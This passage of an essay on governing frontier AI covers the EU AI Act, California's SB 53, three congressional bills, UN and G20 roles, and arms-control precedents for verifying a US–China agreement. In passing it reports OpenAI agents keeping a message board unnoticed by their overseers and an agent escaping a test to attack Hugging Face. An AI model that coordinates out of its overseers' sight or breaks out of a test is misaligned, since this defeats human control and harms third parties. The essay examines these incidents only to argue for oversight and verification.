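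Political pressure is the other weakness. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the models that many AI products are built on, and that the EU has since moved away from safety, partly for fear of an American backlash. That fear is reasonable. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the United States barred entry to a former commissioner who had championed that law. The administration might defend Anthropic less eagerly than it defended X.

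### What the states can do

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 matter well beyond the state.

SB 53 goes further than an ordinary product law by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But the state has no team to repeat those assessments, so it has to rely on the companies' own findings. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $68 billion a year.

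Lawsuits are more threatening. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A month earlier, eight other state attorneys general had sued the company, accusing it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. Tech Policy Press reported that Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

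A lawsuit can partly substitute for an inspection, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath. In the 1990s, state lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, including records of what they knew about the dangers of smoking. But those cases took years, and a court can't test a model that is due out next month. State attorneys general don't answer to Trump, but California's politicians have reason to be cautious because the state depends on the industry for jobs and taxes.

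### Three bills in Congress

Congress could give the American centre the powers it lacks. By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. Except for its last row, the table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

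| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before a release | No general approval needed | The regulator must approve it | The model must meet government standards |
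| Limit on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets one |
| Closest developer proposal | Google's certification plan | Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan | Amodei's November outline |

FRONTIER mainly requires companies to disclose more. Under the original July version, a developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, explains that such a developer would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit if it had at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

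*Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the July version would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This emergency power could have stopped OpenAI's test runs in July, but only if someone had told the secretary about them in time. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could legally continue until the danger was imminent.

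Google wants something similar in ordinary times but would like the emergency power less, because it objects to officials blocking models at their discretion. OpenAI's request for independent audits also fits FRONTIER well, although OpenAI wants the states to require them.

MONITOR would replace this after-the-fact power with a licence, so no company could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be better for developers as well as the public, since a law would have to state who decides and on what grounds. Zuckerberg, who opposes even a month's delay, would probably disagree.

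In September Schiff had called truly independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and wanted a law to require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). SAFE AI would give this job to government employees, who would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

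SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. The regulator could hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing new models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It could use these powers to impose Amodei's waiting period, Lifland's cap on computing power or Pachocki's perplexity limit. The liability rule appears to go further than Amodei's proposal, which would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

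All three bills are tougher than the draft Anthropic's staff had given to congressional offices, so it would be wrong to say Congress merely copied what the industry gave it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

A September Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the Republican behind SAFE AI, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

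SAFE AI would grant impressive powers, but most would not take effect until 18 months after the bill was signed. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, which could be too late to prevent the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and it would be the most important part of the law until the others did.

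The regulator would also need far more money. Placing ten evaluators in each of the five main American developers, at $300,000 a year each for pay and other costs, would come to $15 million a year. That is 50% more than CAISI's whole budget, and it excludes computers and test development.

These bills will be hard to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Even if one became law, a commerce secretary chosen by the president would decide which models to block. That is a good reason to require written findings and give companies a quick appeal to a court.

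### What the UN and the G20 could add

The UN can spread knowledge about AI but can't inspect a developer. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises research for governments without telling them what to do, and the Global Dialogue gives them a place to discuss it. This would help a small country without its own testers, but the panel can't make Anthropic or DeepSeek show it an unreleased model.

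Chatham House also doubts that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and notes that spending cuts have made the problem worse. It warns that negotiating by consensus tends to produce whatever the least willing country will accept. The vote on the panel shows that the UN can act without consensus, but the 117 countries that voted to appoint the panel's members could not make the United States listen to the panel.

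Britain hopes to get its single set of global standards through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. The G20 has no inspectors and its declarations aren't binding, but standards it backs can still take effect. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders backed tougher international standards for bank capital, and national regulators then wrote them into their own rules.

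That worked, to the extent it did, because the main financial centres already had regulators with the power to enter banks and inspect their books. Few countries have anything comparable for AI. A British agreement on how to test models or report incidents would still be useful, because it would give regulators something to enforce as they gained powers and save developers from repeating the same test in every country. It would be much less useful if the United States signed it and then left CAISI with $10 million.

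Burnham's proposed pact on human control of AI is simpler. Almost any government could sign it, because the principle doesn't specify what counts as control. Control could mean that a person approves every action an agent takes, reads a daily summary or merely has access to an off switch. The people in charge of OpenAI's agents in July didn't notice the message board.

A regulator could specify what the principle requires. For example, SAFE AI would let officials require particular levels of human oversight, and signatories to Burnham's pact could adopt the same levels and have someone check compliance. Without such requirements and checks, a government could sign the pact without making its developers change anything.

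### Enforcing rules on another country's company

A country without a leading developer can still punish one based elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic want European customers, and the EU has fined American technology companies billions of euros over competition and privacy. It also requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to name a representative in the EU, so that officials have someone to contact and companies can't claim to be beyond the EU's reach.

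Preventing harm is more difficult. A company that dislikes a country's rules can stop selling there, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its new models from the EU. This protects Europeans from unsafe products but not from an agent that escapes from a test in California, which could reach Europe whether or not the company sells there. Britain and Australia have even less leverage because their markets are smaller.

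Some countries control supplies or facilities that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. A country that hosts a data centre can inspect the building or cut off its power. These are powerful threats but too blunt to enforce ordinary safety rules. The Netherlands is unlikely to stop chip production because Anthropic filed a poor risk assessment, and the United States could retaliate against any country that tried.

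The EU hoped that companies would find it easier to follow its rules everywhere than to run a different system for Europe. Chatham House finds that this has not happened with AI, and that many countries have instead sought investment or closer ties with Washington or Beijing. It adds that the United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate alone. Foreign regulators can therefore penalize carelessness, but routine inspection of American developers still depends mostly on American law.

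### Why weak regulators make the companies stronger

To write a good rule, a regulator has to know what the newest models can do and which safeguards work. Frontier developers have the models, most of the experts and most of the computing power. A regulator that can't test the models itself has to ask the developers, and its rule will reflect what they already measure and disclose. Such a rule is unlikely to make them reveal anything else, so the regulator is no better informed when it writes the next one.

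Chatham House thinks most regulators lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models independently, can't hire enough technical staff, and rely on voluntary access or developers' own reports. When Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major developer spends in a week.

The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's favourite model for regulation, has had the same problem. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX because the company knew the aircraft best. The regulator did not fully understand a new flight-control system that Boeing had added, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency relied too much on the company even though it had legal powers and a large staff, both of which CAISI lacks.

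AI regulators already get some of their tools from companies. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models, as the first product of its partnership with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale knows a lot about testing, but Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. The test may be excellent, but a centre with $10 million will struggle to check its quality or to build a replacement if one is needed.

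None of this requires bad faith. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted an ignorant regulator. It might also prefer one friendly federal tester to 50 state ones. Whatever its motive, a tester with money and skill would be harder to mislead, so governments should grant the request.

### Ways out of the circle

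ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September with allies including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. They asked Congress for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. Government standards would stop companies from openly writing their own rules, but officials who lacked expertise might still copy the companies' suggestions.

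Money and legal standing would help with that. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the American centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would prevent a president from abolishing the centre by renaming or reorganising it, although Congress would still have to vote the money each year. A levy on developers' revenue would be a more reliable source of funding. Even a 0.1 per cent levy on a single developer with revenue of $68 billion would raise nearly seven times the centre's present budget.

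The Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines a levy with on-site inspectors. It collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, stations its own inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant, and moves them after a limited number of years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. SAFE AI's embedded evaluators could work the same way. But the commission's formal independence has limits too, since Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

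FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to private organisations, which might then depend on the AI companies for work. The July version of FRONTIER would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the testers are still independent of the industry. These reports would be useful, but Congress would learn of a loss of independence only after it had begun.

Governments also lack some of the methods they need. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say the science of verification, which would let companies prove that they were keeping their promises, is still at an early stage, but they want governments to invest in it anyway. A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the American centre track how far AI systems research and develop their successors by themselves. Its sponsors present it as a response to the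 AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (Office of Rep. Whitesides). The centre could begin this work long before Congress agreed on a limit on the pace of AI development, and would need the results to set one.

European governments could also combine Britain's skilled testers, who have no legal right of access to models, with the legal rights of the EU, which has too few testers. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test models, and people trained at the British institute would be an obvious choice. Britain might worry that companies would then stop giving it voluntary access, but Anthropic has already shown that such access is worth little when a company changes its mind.

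## Whether a government's record rules out an agreement

European regulators can fine an American developer, but no agreement to slow AI down would work without the United States and China. Other governments have reasons to distrust both. The Trump administration has withdrawn the United States from dozens of international organisations, and China hides much of what its state and companies do.

### Proposals and promises

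A factory owner who dumps waste in a river can still be right that dumping should be illegal. The same is true of governments and companies. Rejecting an idea because its proponent behaves badly is a fallacy called *tu quoque* ("you too").

A promise is different because its value depends on whether the speaker will keep it, and a statement of fact that nobody else can check is only as reliable as the person making it. When Anthropic told Congress that the summer's hacking came from badly configured tests, lawmakers had to rely on the company's honesty, so its record was relevant.

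The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that people may lose their standing to condemn an act if they have done something similar, even when the condemnation is true. Washington would be in this position if it protested about a Chinese agent that had broken into an American company. A written rule helps because a government can point to a breach without claiming to be better than the country that broke the rule.

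Some simple arithmetic shows how much trust a deal needs. Suppose a government gains B if both sides keep the deal, loses X on average if the other side cheats, and gains nothing without a deal. If p is the probability that the other side keeps its word, signing is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)X, which means that

p > X / (B + X).

The other side's record affects p, while the terms of the deal largely determine X. The numbers in the table are invented, and B is always 1. Being deceived about a long pause causes a loss of 4, but good inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 0.5.

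| Deal | Average loss if the other side cheats | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Long pause, no inspection | 4 | 80% |
| Long pause, good inspection | 0.85 | 46% |
| Exchange of warnings, no inspection | 0.25 | 20% |

A government that thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word should refuse the first deal and accept the other two. Inspection would probably help more than the table shows, because a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

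### When a record counts against an institution

Agreements often create an institution to run them, and a government may reasonably ask whether a country with a poor record should have a part in it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to judge such institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to make rules and to penalize those who break them. They thought it unrealistic to demand a worldwide democracy, but they also thought the consent of states was too weak a test, because many governments don't represent their own people.

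They proposed several conditions instead. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, and it must provide benefits that countries could not otherwise get. It needs integrity, which it lacks if there is a glaring gap between its conduct and its declared procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

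None of these conditions requires the founders to be virtuous. If American officials ran an AI inspectorate, supplied most of its information or could stop it from investigating American companies, America's record would give outsiders good reason to doubt its integrity. The record matters much less if the United States only proposes the inspectorate and then submits to it like everyone else.

Under this theory, China's consent would add little legitimacy, since its people can't vote out their government, but an agreement without China would leave its developers free to continue. A deal between Trump and Xi would cover nearly all frontier developers but lack the consent of the other democracies exposed to their accidents. Asked in September whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that the UN should be the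 main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Two agreements and two acts of force

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a new UN commission with his government's plan for international control of atomic energy. Seventeen days later the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, wrote that the test had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament.

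The tests made the offer look insincere, but its terms were a bigger obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to an international authority before the Americans gave up their bombs. Baruch also wanted to prevent any country from vetoing the punishment of a violator. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and leave the details of control until later. Each government asked the other to take the first serious risk. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he would probably have refused even if the Americans had cancelled the tests.

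Twenty-six years later the United States took a more hostile action and still reached an agreement. On 9 May 1972 American aircraft mined the harbour at Haiphong, the North Vietnamese port where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. Some Soviet leaders wanted to cancel President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow, but it went ahead. On 26 May, again 17 days later, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements. One was a treaty that limited each country to two missile defence sites. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

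Brezhnev could agree to a missile freeze with Nixon without thinking well of him. Both countries were spending huge sums on weapons that the other could cancel out by building more, and their forces were similar enough for each to accept a freeze. They could also count each other's missile silos by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints.

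The Soviet Union did cheat on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar was a violation, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. The cheating did little military harm because the radar was never finished.

A worse flaw in SALT I was that it did not limit warheads. Satellite images could show how many launchers each country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries went on to add many more warheads to their missiles. As Kaplan warned, a limit on pretraining loss alone could have the same flaw.

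### An agency that exempts its sponsors

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957. Between 1953 and 1960 the American stockpile grew from just over 1,000 nuclear weapons to more than 18,000. The agency's first director was a former American congressman, and about a quarter of its regular budget has since come from the United States.

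The rules favoured the United States and the other nuclear powers too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's inspections. The five countries that had tested a bomb by then, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council, could keep their weapons and let inspectors in only where they chose. In return they promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, and the others were to get help with nuclear power.

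Most countries accepted the treaty's unequal bargain because it gave them some assurance about their neighbours. By Buchanan and Keohane's standards, that benefit counts strongly in the agency's favour, but the five powers' slow progress on disarmament counts against the treaty because it shows a gap between conduct and declared goals.

The United States sponsored the International Atomic Energy Agency but has not controlled what the agency's inspectors find. In March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted American claims by telling the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were not authentic and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The agency could not make the United States act on these findings, and the invasion of Iraq began two weeks later. The United States then tried to deny ElBaradei a third term and failed.

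Until 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in Iraq mostly visited sites that the government had declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme, parts of which were in buildings close to those they inspected. The agency later negotiated wider rights of access. AI inspectors who saw only the data centres and training runs that a company declared could also miss undeclared work. Even an honest declaration could be incomplete, since a company may not know everything its systems are doing. OpenAI, for example, did not know about its own agents' message board.

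OpenAI's leaders have suggested a similar agency for AI. It could not copy the exemption for the leading powers, because the United States and China build nearly all the frontier models, and exempting them would leave almost nothing to inspect.

### DuPont's change of side

DuPont had a poor record on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that governments agreed to limit in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It then spent a decade opposing regulation, and cut back its search for substitutes when new American limits began to look unlikely.

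When DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986, the US government was already moving in the same direction. It had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and its diplomats soon proposed a near-total phase-out. DuPont's support removed a domestic obstacle, but unlike Amodei and Altman, the company did not have to persuade a hostile president. DuPont is therefore a better precedent for a company changing its own position than for one changing its government's position.

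DuPont hesitated even after the protocol. In early March 1988, three senators asked the company to honour its old promise, and its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out production. By then the public no longer depended on the company's promise, because governments had agreed to limit all producers.

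The protocol also gave other countries reasons to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. China and India joined after governments agreed on the fund.

Governments report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, but anyone with the right instruments can check for cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced about half of the increase to eastern China using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

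### What separated the agreements that worked

| | Awkward record | What the parties gave up | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Bomb tests at Bikini | Soviet secrecy and bomb project early, American bombs later | Inspectors, whom Stalin would not admit |
| SALT I | Mines at Haiphong | Similar limits on launchers and missile defence | Each country's own satellites |
| Atomic energy agency | A fast-growing American arsenal | Bombs for most countries, little for five | Inspectors, with gaps |
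| Montreal Protocol | DuPont's years of lobbying | CFCs for everyone, later for poorer countries | Trade figures and air samples |

The sponsor or its leading company had an awkward record in every case, so the record can't explain why the Baruch Plan failed and the others did not. The order and balance of the concessions and the method of verification explain more. SALT I and the Montreal Protocol worked partly because governments could detect much of the cheating without needing permission for on-site inspections.

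These four cases show that it is possible to make a useful agreement with a government while it is behaving badly. They can't prove a general rule. Most people would count three of them as successes, whereas many less famous negotiations have failed, some perhaps because one side was thought dishonest.

A government's record of leaving agreements is a more serious problem than hypocrisy. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, although International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A country that signs an AI agreement with one president has to consider whether the next will stay in it. It could ask for early gains, or for both sides to make concessions in small steps, so that neither loses much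 if the other leaves.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed about AI

Relations between the United States and China were no friendlier than they had been at earlier negotiations. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and Kratsios accused Chinese organisations in a memo of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI during the visit but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) recalls in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

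The United States and China got further in Washington in September, in the same week as the Security Council meeting. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), confirmed both. The White House also said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement called it artificial intelligence throughout.

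The United States and China have separately described the same commitment, so both at least acknowledge making it. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

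The channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents needs little trust. If the United States warns China about an escaped American agent and never receives a warning in return, it has lost very little, and Chinese engineers may have stopped an attack that could have spread. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

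A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how to fill that gap. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. An AI version could require notice when an agent breaks into computers in the other country, for example, or when someone steals a powerful model.

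Even a precise list would not guarantee a warning. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The American government can't warn China about incidents it doesn't know about, and no federal law yet requires developers to report them. The reporting duties in the bills before Congress would therefore make the channel more useful to China as well as to Americans.

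The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced less than the headlines suggested. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Anthropic had asked the government to close that rental gap. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly but left the disputes over chips unresolved. Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

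Trump said the US and China agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the guardrails as "minimum" instead. A joint guardrail could be a strict rule that binds both countries, while a minimum guardrail could be very weak. Without a published text, neither phrase commits either country to anything.

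The agreement on military AI has the same problem. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent describing it on American television the day after the summit. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing its next target, but the second might not, because one drone strike is hardly a major operation. Under the second, a general who approved an invasion could also leave every later decision to machines.

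China's account of the talks, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

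Xi had accepted a firmer commitment in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. That commitment was narrower, and neither country could check it, but each could quote it back to the other. If a Chinese commander handed a battle over to AI, American diplomats could cite only Bessent's memory of a conversation.

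Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish an agreed sentence about military decisions without giving away chips or secrets. If they won't do even that, other governments should assume that the two leaders understood their earlier conversation differently.

### How a treaty could make things worse

Some sceptics would prefer that the two leaders sign nothing binding. Shortly after Trump returned to office, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that dialogue is wise but that it would be foolish for the United States to accept formal limits. They argue that countries cheat when their security is at stake and that agreements will never bind illiberal ones. They expect that American companies would obey the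 rules while Chinese companies caught up or overtook them.

They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" means. A rule about safe AI could become a rule about what AI may say, which would conflict with American protections for free speech. This worry is realistic, since China tests chatbots for forbidden political content. Authoritarian governments could also use the negotiations to weaken international norms, as McBride and Thierer say Russia and China have done with the internet.

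The Biological Weapons Convention is a better example for their argument than any they use. It opened for signature six weeks before SALT I, banned an entire class of weapons and included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Many Western officials believed for years that the danger had passed. An AI treaty without inspections could be worse than none if governments relied on it and stopped preparing for an attack.

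But the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in the same spring as the Biological Weapons Convention, and satellite photographs showed the worst known violation of it. The convention is a reason to avoid large promises that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that all promises are useless. Nor did it cause the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had existed for decades. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little military use for them.

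The sceptics' claim about illiberal countries is too strong for the same reason. The Soviet Union was illiberal and kept most of the limits in SALT I, because breaking them would have brought back the race it wanted to avoid. McBride and Thierer cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding text on military AI in 2024 as a sign that illiberal countries won't take part. In February 2026 a conference in Spain produced another such text, and the United States did not sign that one.

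A treaty also does not have to bind a country permanently. The freeze on launchers lasted five years, and the missile defence treaty allowed either country to leave. An AI agreement could expire after a year unless both sides renewed it, which would limit the damage from choosing a bad measure of progress or trusting the wrong government.

### Checking a rival's AI

The verification objection is harder to answer. McBride and Thierer point out that nuclear weapons need rare, expensive or bulky parts, so inspectors know what to look for. Checking an AI system would probably require deep access to models, data and private code, and they think countries would be very unlikely to give a rival that access.

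Some methods would need less access than that. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a scheme for checking large training runs:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data and code, that explains how training produced each snapshot.
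3. Inspectors take chips at random and have part of the recorded training repeated. If the result doesn't match the snapshot, the developer has lied about the run.
4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

The developer could repeat the training on computers that both sides trust, so its data and code would not have to leave the building. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, which makes them easier to track. China would still have reason to fear that its rival had built spying equipment into the chips, and smuggling and China's own chip production would leave some chips untracked.

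The scheme's main weakness is that Shavit designed it for large training runs. It would have missed the test behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it could miss models trained with little computing power. A treaty against a huge secret training run might therefore be possible years before a treaty against careless testing or automated AI research. Outsiders have no equivalent of an air sample for detecting either of those, although they have occasionally found traces of an accident, such as the posts on the German wiki.

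In Leicht and Singer's article, Singer argues that China's rejection of a slowdown reflects its rivalry with the United States more than a permanent position, and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is speculative, but the Soviet Union, which refused to admit inspectors in 1946, agreed in 1987 to let Americans watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock.

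Governments can prepare for a change of mind in Beijing or Washington without trusting either. They can fund research on verification, test the methods on companies that volunteer, and agree with rivals on how to report accidents. McBride and Thierer are right that the United States should not accept a binding pause today on China's word alone, and China has at least as much reason not to accept one on Trump's word. Both could accept a pause more safely once inspectors had shown, at a real data centre, that they could catch a company lying.
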